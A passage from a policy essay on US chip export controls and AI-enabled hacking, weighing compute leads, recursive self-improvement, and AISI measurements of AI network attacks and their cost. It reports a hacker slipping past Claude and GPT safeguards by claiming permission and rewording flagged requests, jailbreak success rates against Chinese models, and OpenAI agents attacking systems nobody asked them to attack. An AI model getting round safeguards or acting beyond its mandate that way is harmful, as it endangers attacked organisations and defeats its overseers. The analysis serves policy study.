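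*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that the controls helped China fix weak points in its supply chain. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports that shares in Chinese suppliers of AI chips surged after Washington tightened its rules in November 2026. Investors evidently expect more demand for Chinese chips. Demand doesn't ensure supply, however, and Schneider argues that Chinese chipmakers couldn't produce even their present "meager amounts" without foreign tools that the United States could control. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who think tighter controls could speed the move to domestic chips but also partly constrain access to advanced computing power. If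 they are right about the constraint, China does not have all the compute it wants.

Mowshowitz doubts that selling more chips would slow China down. He argues that Beijing values self-sufficiency highly and would step in to favour Huawei as soon as Nvidia's sales threatened it. Patel pointed out that Tesla's cars and Apple's phones sold well in China without stopping Chinese companies from overtaking them. Huang replied that people can switch cars easily, but developers find it very hard to leave a computing system they have built on. Patel noted that American labs run their models on several kinds of chip, though Huang said this takes a lot of work.

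Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a rough test of the objection. Under more permissive controls, Rhodium expects the United States to have five times as much compute as China in 2030, or three times as much if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. Under strict, well-enforced controls, it expects a ratio of 17 if China's expansion is weak and five if it succeeds. If Huang is completely right, strict controls cause the expansion to succeed and permissive ones cause it to fail, so the ratio is five under either policy. If controls have any smaller effect on China's progress, strict controls leave the United States with a larger lead in 2030.

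The objection has more force over longer periods, because a China with a strong chip industry of its own would be much harder to restrain. Patel granted that China could probably outproduce everyone eventually, but said his concern was with "these few critical years". If AI hacking is most dangerous while defenders are still repairing old software, a country might reasonably accept more Chinese self-reliance in the 2030s in return for more safety now. Self-reliance is a more serious problem for people who want controls to preserve American economic leadership for decades.

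### Interests on both sides

Huang's company, Nvidia, makes money by selling chips, and Fortune (2025) reported that he expected China to become a $50 billion market within two or three years. So far, licensed H200 shipments to Chinese customers have been small, making up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Schneider thinks that, in terms of commercial interests alone, only Nvidia and its American rival AMD gain from exporting AI chips to China.

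American AI labs have interests too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". His company competes with Chinese labs, which would have a harder time without those chips. While chips are scarce, American labs also benefit when fewer go abroad. Huang complained to Patel that the controls sacrifice a whole market "all for the benefit of one company", apparently meaning Anthropic. Mowshowitz opposes the sales even though he owns Nvidia shares, but he also believes Nvidia can sell every chip it makes elsewhere.

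Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 amid reports of chips diverted to China, but the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Nvidia. The following week he told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He had previously said he was certain this was not happening (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*). When Patel questioned whether China could make enough chips and memory, Huang mostly relied on his own authority. His change of mind about smuggling is a good reason to check those answers against independent figures.

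## The case that hacking is the wrong reason for a lead

Someone can reject everything Huang says about Chinese chips and still doubt that hacking is a central reason for an American compute lead. Some doubters think AI hacking will do less harm than people feared in April. Others take the harm seriously but expect attackers to get strong AI regardless, so they want governments to focus on making computer systems more secure. Some of the firmest supporters of a lead want it mainly for other reasons.

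### Whether people overrate AI hacking

Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk supports tighter controls but suspects that cyber is a "shiny object". "Claude Mythos 3.0 won't be able to keep the Strait of Hormuz open," he writes.

Schneider's first reason is that a new military technology is most effective when it first appears and surprises adversaries, who then adapt. He thinks the way to adapt to AI hacking is already clear: armed forces can take important networks off the internet, connect nearby units directly to each other, partition the internet and run secure communications over dedicated wires. He expects any first-mover advantage to be short-lived, particularly in software.

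He also argues that wars still use up enormous quantities of equipment, as Ukraine has shown. Until robots can build robot armies, he says, the United States will need factories that make weapons cheap enough to lose in large numbers. He does think AI matters in war, but his examples are targeting and logistics in the American air campaign over Iran, and he thinks command and control will probably come next.

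These arguments are stronger against a lead for attack than against a lead for protection. An army can take a command network off the internet, but a bank that did the same would cut off its customers. Hospitals and water utilities are worth defending even if attacks on them wouldn't decide a war. The surprise of any one model fades, but the next model may find flaws that the last one missed, so a country that stays ahead could gain a new advantage with each generation.

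Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has a different reason for doubt. He has argued about the risks of open-weight models for years and thinks people have exaggerated them. But he took hacking more seriously than earlier warnings. In his Interconnects article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he wrote that fears about OpenAI's GPT-4, such as help with biological weapons, had been more hypothetical, whereas the weakness of computer systems was "far more tangible".

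By September, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, that could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In simulated tests by these Anthropic researchers, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

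Lambert published *The cyber risk discourse is broken* more than a month after Zhipu released the model. He pointed out that people had described Mythos as a weapon that could destabilise society in the wrong hands. Now anyone could download a model about as capable, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as "an acceleration" rather than "a step change in risk". He wrote that the people issuing warnings were "set up to be wrong" and had in effect made a prediction that events could refute.

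A wave of serious vulnerabilities followed, which some people called Black October. It included flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked on their podcast whether they had been wrong (Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*). Lambert reexamined the claim in writing on 30 October (Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

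He wrote that he "largely" stood by it but was "nervous", and that he was not a security expert. He mainly took back the word "fine". He now expects the software industry to have to change how it works, at considerable expense, and he conceded that "fine" undersells this to anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had soberly predicted an era of instability. He still objected to stronger language, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's warning in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

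Lambert's remaining confidence comes partly from the number of steps an attack takes. He cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. Finding such a flaw is serious, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. So far, he writes, the trouble has mostly affected people who run large digital products. He sees reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working, because they show more people working on repairs.

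Lambert's evidence is weaker than it looks. A quiet month is weak evidence about espionage, because spies try not to be noticed. His claim is also about an open-weight Mythos in April, but GLM-5.3 arrived after Anthropic's partners had spent months using Mythos Preview to repair software. Fasano and colleagues write that those partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. If attackers had received the model in April, all those flaws would still have been in the software. A mild September could therefore mean either that the danger was always modest or that the defenders' head start worked.

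Even if Lambert is right, a compute lead could help against hacking, since slowing an acceleration gives defenders more time. But the benefit would be smaller, and hacking alone would be less likely to justify the controls.

### Whether restriction is the wrong remedy

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Tom Uren, who writes about cybersecurity policy, agreed in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), and concluded that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He argues that they should worry less about guardrails and export bans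 on models, and more about securing government and private systems.

Uren's most vivid example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two American models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His instructions were often vague, and the models worked out the rest, including researching exposed services and writing exploits. He told them he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren argues that a model often can't tell a criminal from a legitimate security tester without knowing the user's intent. He adds that the hacker could now do the same work with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own machine.

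That case is good evidence that ordinary crime doesn't need a frontier model, but poor evidence about a state that wants to break into well-defended networks. When Uren wrote, the best independent test he could cite found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks but worse than American models at finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 has since made his forecast look much more plausible, though models the size of Kimi K3 still don't fit on a desktop computer.

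The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also predicts strong open models soon, and warns that restricting access in the meantime concentrates power. If a few companies and agencies decide who may use the best models, they can favour allies and punish critics, and foreign governments that see Washington cut off access may turn to Chinese models instead. The paper also warns that restriction leads to neglect of patching and other defences. The Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian agency for this work. The paper calls for more money for patching and for tools that recognise an intruder's behaviour even when the flaw being exploited is unknown.

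The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to restricting access to AI models because doing so leaves out defenders. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to 200, but it still excludes almost every bank, hospital and utility. R Street argues that AI has sped up the race to find and fix flaws without changing how it works. If a bank and an attacker have the same AI model, it argues, the bank has the advantage because it can search its own source code and permanently repair the flaws it finds.

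To support its claim that attackers already have comparable tools, R Street cites a test by Aisle, a start-up that sells help with repairing vulnerabilities. Aisle gave eight cheap open-weight models the code containing the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and all eight detected it. One cost 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge for use. But Aisle had already picked out the relevant code. Recognising a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than searching a whole operating system for one, and it doesn't produce an exploit. The test shows that small models can help with part of the work of finding and exploiting flaws.

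Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, takes a position similar to Uren's. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he expects hackers to use open-weight models to find zero-days in secret and to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. He wants the debate to move beyond keeping frontier models from attackers.

Most of this criticism concerns limits on who may use American models, so it doesn't directly apply to chips. A government could give every American hospital a Mythos-class model and still refuse to sell chips to China. R Street's bank would be safer still if its attacker had a worse model or could run fewer copies of it. Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. That is close to McGuire's argument that a lead gives time for repairs.

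Another weakness in the claim that hacking ability will spread anyway is that a compute lead might slow the spread. The open-weight models Uren has in mind, Kimi and Qwen, come from Chinese companies, as does GLM-5.3. With less compute, those companies would probably release their next models later.

The question of priorities still applies. Refusing a chip licence costs the Treasury almost nothing, while securing thousands of water utilities takes years of money and staff. If Congress treats refusing licences as a substitute for that work, the United States could hold a long lead and gain little from it. Someone can accept this argument against relying on a lead and still want one.

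### Anthropic's larger reasons for a lead

Anthropic doesn't put hacking first in its case for staying ahead of China, even though it built Mythos. It published its fullest version of that case, *2028* (2026), in May 2026, five weeks after announcing the model. The paper describes two versions of the year 2028. In one, Washington has tightened controls on chips and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models, and the United States leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese labs are nearly level.

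The first danger in the paper is automated repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch, report and arrest others, which has limited how much they could repress. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this limit. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and notes that China exports such systems to other autocracies.

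Anthropic also points to military power. It says the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. The company expects that a government could field a new capability like this within weeks. It adds that AI will speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead in AI would grow into a lead across military technology.

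Like McGuire, Anthropic argues that a lead would leave room for safety work that a close race discourages. It thinks Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

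Anthropic uses Mythos as an illustration in the paper. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Anthropic writes, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic also mentions that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. But Anthropic treats the model mainly as a sign that AI in general is speeding up.

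These larger dangers are harder to connect to a compute lead than the paper suggests. China runs its surveillance in Xinjiang with technology it already has. An American lead wouldn't end that surveillance, though it might delay better tools for repression and give other countries an alternative to Chinese suppliers. The safety argument connects more directly to a lead, provided that American companies use the lead to work on safety rather than to go faster.

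Bauschard (2026) objects more broadly in *The Race to What?* that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. Anthropic partly accepts the last point. It says that being ahead in models is not enough, and that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster.

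### Recursive self-improvement and a slower frontier

If recursive self-improvement works as its believers expect, it would answer some of Bauschard's questions. Labs improve AI by running experiments, which take compute and researchers. As AI does more of the research, compute increasingly supplies the researchers too. A lab with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, find better methods sooner, and use the resulting model to do the next round of research. Anthropic argues that this would turn an advantage in compute into an advantage in algorithms, and then into a lasting lead in AI.

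As with hacking, faster progress would make the same lag matter more. If self-improvement tripled the speed of progress, a follower six months behind would be missing as much progress as now takes 18 months. If progress kept accelerating, the gap in ability would keep widening even if the lag stayed at six months.

Rhodium Group considers AI self-improvement central to the debate over controls. It describes a spectrum, from the use of AI to write code and tune chips, which labs have done for years, to "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people. Full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be near. Rhodium says the main disagreement is over whether reaching it would give the leader a decisive advantage or whether the effects would arrive gradually. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe the United States has a limited window to use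 its compute lead, while Huang and his allies treat self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI.

Rhodium expects the United States to have 12 times as much compute as China in 2027 under strict, well-enforced controls, and seven times as much under a more permissive policy. By 2030, the benefit of strict controls depends heavily on how well China's own chip industry does. So anyone who expects full self-improvement within a year or so has a strong reason to want strict controls now, even if Huang is right about the longer run.

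Anthropic's chief executive recently added an argument that seems to point the other way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) calls for AI companies to slow down how quickly they make their models more capable. He was concerned that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He was also concerned about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

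He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two would let researchers make much safer models, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to see what goes wrong. In 2023, nobody would have known what to do with the extra time.

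Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead. In his essay, he repeats his opposition to chip sales and asks Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked this combination. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Amodei rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and repeated that talks with China should go together with export controls.

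Rhodium reasons that if AI self-improvement is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if something also slows China down. This argument for the strictest possible controls doesn't rely on any claim about Chinese hackers, but it does assume that the controls work. If Chinese labs kept up their pace with smuggled chips and copied models, an American slowdown would use up the lead that was supposed to make slowing down safe.

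Amodei's September essay discusses hacking mostly as something that AI might do without orders. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of AIs could take over much of the internet. A compute lead over China offers little protection against a swarm that starts in an American data centre, which is one reason he wants American companies to slow down too.

### Strict controls without the hacking argument

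In its paper, Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI. All three recommendations would still follow from the rest of the paper if every sentence about Mythos were removed. Hacking is therefore not central to Anthropic's case under the difference test, which is whether policy would change if hacking were dropped from the reasoning. By the same test, hacking is not central to Schneider's support for controls. He worries about Chinese military power as a whole, and calls China's dependence on American chipmaking tools the most important lever the United States has.

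People who support strict controls may not think hacking is a central reason for them. A critic who shows that hacking is overrated has therefore not shown that the United States should sell China more chips.

Whether the main reason for a lead is hacking or self-improvement does affect some decisions. Suppose Washington is considering a licence for a modest number of older chips, scattered across many small Chinese data centres. The chips would add little to an attempt at full self-improvement, which would probably need large amounts of compute working closely together, but they could still run finished models for hackers or the police. Someone who mainly fears self-improvement might approve the licence in exchange for something else, while someone who mainly fears hacking would have more reason to refuse.

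Hacking may also matter more for winning political support for a lead than as a reason for wanting one. Anthropic could demonstrate Mythos to House members in a briefing, but recursive self-improvement would be much harder to demonstrate. Hacking could change policy by winning votes for controls that their drafters want mainly for other reasons.

### Hacking as the first danger people can measure

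People who put hacking at the centre can grant that repression, war and self-improvement are larger dangers and still reply, with good reason, that nobody has been able to measure them yet. Researchers can safely test a model's hacking ability and compare it with last year's, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. They have no such test for whether a lead in AI would decide a war. Bauschard's complaint that the danger is asserted and not demonstrated therefore applies much less to hacking.

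In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that for years AI looked to most policymakers like another consumer app, and those who expected something on the scale of nuclear weapons had little evidence to show them. He thinks Mythos Preview proved that AI models are "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He expects hacking to be only the first such risk, with biological risks possibly next and serious risks from autonomous AI soon after.

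On this view, hacking supports the case for a lead as evidence of how dangerous abilities can emerge and spread. It shows that a company trying to build a better general model can end up with a dangerous ability it did not train for, and that rivals can match that ability within months. Both facts are relevant to every other danger in Anthropic's paper. If abilities in weapons design or AI research arrive in the same way, a government that waits for proof of each one will act too late.

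But AI can become dangerous more easily in software than in most fields. A model can try thousands of attacks on a copy of a program and learn at once which ones succeed. Designing a weapon requires building and testing physical things, and Schneider's point about the Strait of Hormuz applies to much of military power. The jump in hacking ability is therefore better evidence about AI research, where models also work in code and get quick results, than about war or repression.

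The evidence can also count against the larger fears about AI. If Lambert is right that an openly available model as capable as Mythos would bring more trouble but no catastrophe, then the first danger anyone could measure will have turned out milder than many people predicted. Those who cite Mythos as a warning about other dangers would have to account for that result.

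## How much compute AI hacking needs

Huang never said how much compute dangerous hacking takes. A country needs compute both to train a capable model and to run it. Few people outside the AI companies know how much training takes. The cost of running a model is easier to study, because anyone with access to one can give it a task and add up the bill. Many of the best measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

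### Training a model that can hack

If hacking ability comes with general ability, as Anthropic says it did for Mythos Preview, training a strong hacking model takes about as much compute as training a strong general one.

AI models can gain hacking ability suddenly. Carlini and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's models could exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, did so 181 times.

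A modest improvement in general skill could produce a jump like this, because an exploit takes many steps and one mistake can ruin it. In an invented example with 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time succeeds in about 1 percent of attempts (0.8^20 ≈ 0.012), while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time succeeds in about 36 percent (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). A hacking ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly even though the compute behind it rises smoothly.

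In its June review, Epoch AI measured the jump by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test exploit building. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90 percent interval runs from three to 13 months, so the jump was real but its size is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released at around the same time, was about three months ahead.

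Anthropic has not published how much compute went into Mythos Preview. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculates that training took around 10^27 arithmetic operations, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. A forecaster who quotes this guess in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports finding no reliable estimates for recent models.

The guess of 10^27 operations can be converted into a number of chips. A reader commenting on *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the full speed of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 5 × 10^15 operations a second and its price at $3.50 an hour. If a training run averaged 30 percent of full speed, 100,000 of these chips would perform 10^27 operations in about 77 days, for some $650 million. A lab whose chips were a tenth as fast would need a million of them to finish in the same time. CSIS put China's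 total at 4.6 million AI chips of all kinds at the end of 2025, so on these numbers the country may have had enough. It is much more doubtful that any one Chinese lab could get a million chips and make them work together on a single model.

The long-run trend in training compute would also predict roughly 10^27 operations. If Greenblatt is right, Mythos Preview used an ordinary amount of training compute but was well ahead of trend in exploit building, so something other than compute probably explains much of the jump. That would count against the view that whoever has the most chips gets each hacking ability first. But Greenblatt's guess could easily be several times too high or too low.

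Tests of Chinese models' abilities are more informative than estimates of the compute used to train them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, says of models in general that training compute is the easiest thing to measure but tested ability is a better guide to risk. Distillation makes it hard to tell how much compute a Chinese lab would need on its own.

### Making up for a weaker model

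A country with too little training compute can partly make up for it by running a weaker model for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models on a test of difficult science questions. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the models with more training reached with 111,000. That is about 14 times as many tokens, though Ruiloba Portilla's own summary puts the increase at about 25 times.

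Extra tokens can replace training only to a degree, because past a certain number they stopped helping. When he compared two models from the same family, the one with more training tended to gain more from each extra token on the harder tests. Taking over a network is a long, hard task, so extra tokens are probably least able to replace training on the kind of task where a hacker would most want them to.

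The price of a fixed level of ability also falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of AI tests falls 73-fold each year, or 27-fold by a more cautious calculation. These are general tests, and the figures are for running models, not training them. Costs have also fallen on hacking tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released five months later. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

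Even if someone worked out how much compute a given kind of attack needs today, the number would be badly out of date within a year.

### Running an attack on a network

AISI's 32-step simulated attack, "The Last Ones", targets a company with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to take over the whole network. Mythos Preview managed this in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

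Results have since improved. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, doubling the success rate without a new model, and that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 came close to completing the whole attack, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead. Developers have released stronger models since then.

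Models hack better with more tokens, though each extra token helps less. The gain of up to 59 percent that IAPS cites came from raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate (AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). If a model succeeded 20 percent of the time with 10 million tokens and each doubling added five points, it would need 160 million tokens to succeed 40 percent of the time.

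Long attacks also require a minimum number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. The minimum rises with the length of the job. An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work.

Newer models benefit more from a large token budget than older ones did. When AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80 percent chance of completing tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. This is one of the better arguments for Patel's side, because as models improve, a hacker who is short of inference compute misses out on more of what the models can do.

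### What the tests leave out

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, so they are easier targets than well-run organisations, but it is difficult to say how much easier.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) offers some early evidence. Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated company with 13 machines and, in its best run without a defender, took full control of 11 in about four hours. When a second copy of Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker still won, but it needed 12 hours and took full control of only six machines. A smaller defending model made almost no difference.

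These are single runs, and the attacker also took only six machines in another run without a defender, so the lower count may be luck. If a capable defender triples the time an attack takes, the attacker's bill may also roughly triple, which a state could easily pay. The extra eight hours might matter more, because they give a human time to notice the attack.

Networks also differ in ways that one or two tests cannot capture. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes 1,148 simulated networks built from publicly known flaws. Models often gained a foothold but then failed to get further, and larger networks took more work. These networks are simplified too, since each has only one path of attack from machine to machine.

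### The price of a break-in

Published results allow a rough estimate of the cost of taking over a weak network. If each attempt by Mythos Preview has an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 97 percent (1 − 0.7^10). AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, and IAPS says Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to run, so each attempt costs about $425. A success takes 3.3 attempts on average and therefore costs roughly $1,400.

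Three successes in only ten attempts, however, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent, which puts the average cost of a success between roughly $650 and $6,400. Even $6,400 is little to pay for 20 hours of expert work that an attacker can order at any time.

The assumption that attempts are independent is a bigger problem. If a network has an obstacle the model cannot get past, every attempt will fail. That matters more to a spy who needs to get into a particular ministry than to a criminal who is willing to rob any company. Failed attempts on a real network may also alert its owner. The price also excludes the cost of first getting into the network.

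Cheaper models lower the price of an attack only if they can complete it. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19, so an attacker could buy about 70 runs for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts add little if the model has almost no chance of finishing, and V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading hacking model even then. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, costs $46 a run. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

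### What a million hackers would take

Patel contrasted a thousand AI hackers with a million. If each made one attempt at $425, a thousand would cost $425,000 and a million would cost $425 million. A large state could pay either amount, but the price Anthropic charges is a poor guide to whether that state has enough chips.

The LessWrong commenter estimates that a Blackwell chip needs 0.19 hours to process a million tokens for a model with a trillion active parameters. That much chip time costs about 65 cents, while Anthropic charges $25 for a million tokens of input to Mythos Preview. At the commenter's rate, one attempt of 100 million tokens would occupy a chip for 19 hours, and one success would take about 63 hours of chip time. A chip running all week would therefore gain control of two or three networks like AISI's, compared with two for a human expert who worked 40 hours and needed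 20 for each.

On this estimate, one chip does about as much work as one expert, so a million AI hackers would need roughly a million Blackwell chips, a very large part of China's compute. A thousand would need about a thousand chips, which China could easily spare.

The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because writing tokens takes more chip time than reading them, rereading stored text takes less, and Anthropic has not published the size of the model. Even a tenfold error would not change the main result. Chip controls might affect whether China can run hundreds of thousands of AI hackers at once, but they would hardly affect whether it can run a few thousand.

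### Searching for new flaws

A few thousand AI hackers may be enough to break into weak networks, but a search for new flaws has no obvious end. In their search, Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview rate each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a serious flaw. They then assigned separate copies of the model to separate files, starting with the highest-rated.

A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on the video program FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

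At the price of searching OpenBSD, a state could search a thousand programs for about $20 million. That is affordable, but it covers only one pass, and the state would have reason to search again as the software changed and models improved. The search may also find flaws that an attacker can't use. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, Mythos Preview had found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layers of protection kept it from exploiting any of them remotely. It did write exploits for someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine.

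It is also unclear how much of the new bug-finding depends on having the best model. Epoch AI found that after 21 notable organisations began using Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities they published was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on finding vulnerabilities had also risen, so older models might have found many of the same ones. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's clearer advantages are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

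The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, provides one of the few direct comparisons. After its developers had used several AI tools on the code, Mythos Preview found one new low-severity vulnerability and produced four reports that Epoch AI counts as false positives. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Many people replied that curl is among the most closely examined programs anywhere, as the maintainer acknowledges in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The reply is fair, because a model can't find flaws that are no longer there. The result might be very different for software that nobody has searched, such as a hospital's old scheduling system.

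### How far small models can go

In Aisle's test, eight cheap models recognised the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found, but the detailed results look weaker. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Aisle's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reports that the same models did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw. Only one of the eight worked out the whole problem, and another classed the code as robust.

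The models also had trouble recognising safe code. Fort gave six of them the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. Three models reported a flaw every time, and only one was right every time. A model that reports a flaw in everything will catch the real ones, but it is of little use in a search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Aisle also gave the models hints about the kind of flaw to look for.

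Fort's next experiment, described in *System Over Model*, addressed part of this criticism. A simple program had a very cheap OpenAI model read the FreeBSD kernel's roughly 35,000 files one by one, without telling it which ones contained flaws. Other steps in the program then filtered the results. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the related tests cost less than $100 in total.

Hundreds of reports passed the filter, and Fort's team examined the 30 or 40 most promising with help from coding assistants. Some described real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that appeared to be 26 years old. But Fort expects the method to miss many of the more complicated flaws that Aisle has found by other means. The $100 also doesn't include the team's work, and Aisle's business benefits from the idea that the system around a model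 matters more than the model.

Still, the experiment is good evidence that a country doesn't need a frontier model to find some real flaws in important software. It is much weaker evidence that a country can build exploits without one. Fort did not test whether the small models could build a working exploit, and none of them thought of splitting the attack across several messages, as Mythos Preview did to fit it into the available space.

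### Threshold or scale at each stage

Whether Huang's threshold or Patel's scale fits better depends on which of the five stages of an attack it describes and on whether the compute is used for training or inference.

| Stage | What the model needs first | What more inference compute adds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Little for simple flaws, much more for subtle ones | A search of more programs, with falling returns where others have already searched |
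| Building an exploit | A high level of skill, which Opus 4.6 mostly lacked and Mythos Preview has | More attempts, once the model has a reasonable chance of success |
| Getting in | Little if a stolen password or an old flaw is enough | More targets at once |
| Moving through the network | The ability to keep a long task going, and at least 30 million tokens in AISI's test | A better chance on each network, and more networks at once |
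| Reaching the goal | Little for copying files, probably more for damaging machinery | Unclear, because few tests cover this stage |

The evidence on the last stage comes mainly from AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. The later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts, but nobody has shown how more compute would change its chances against a real power station.

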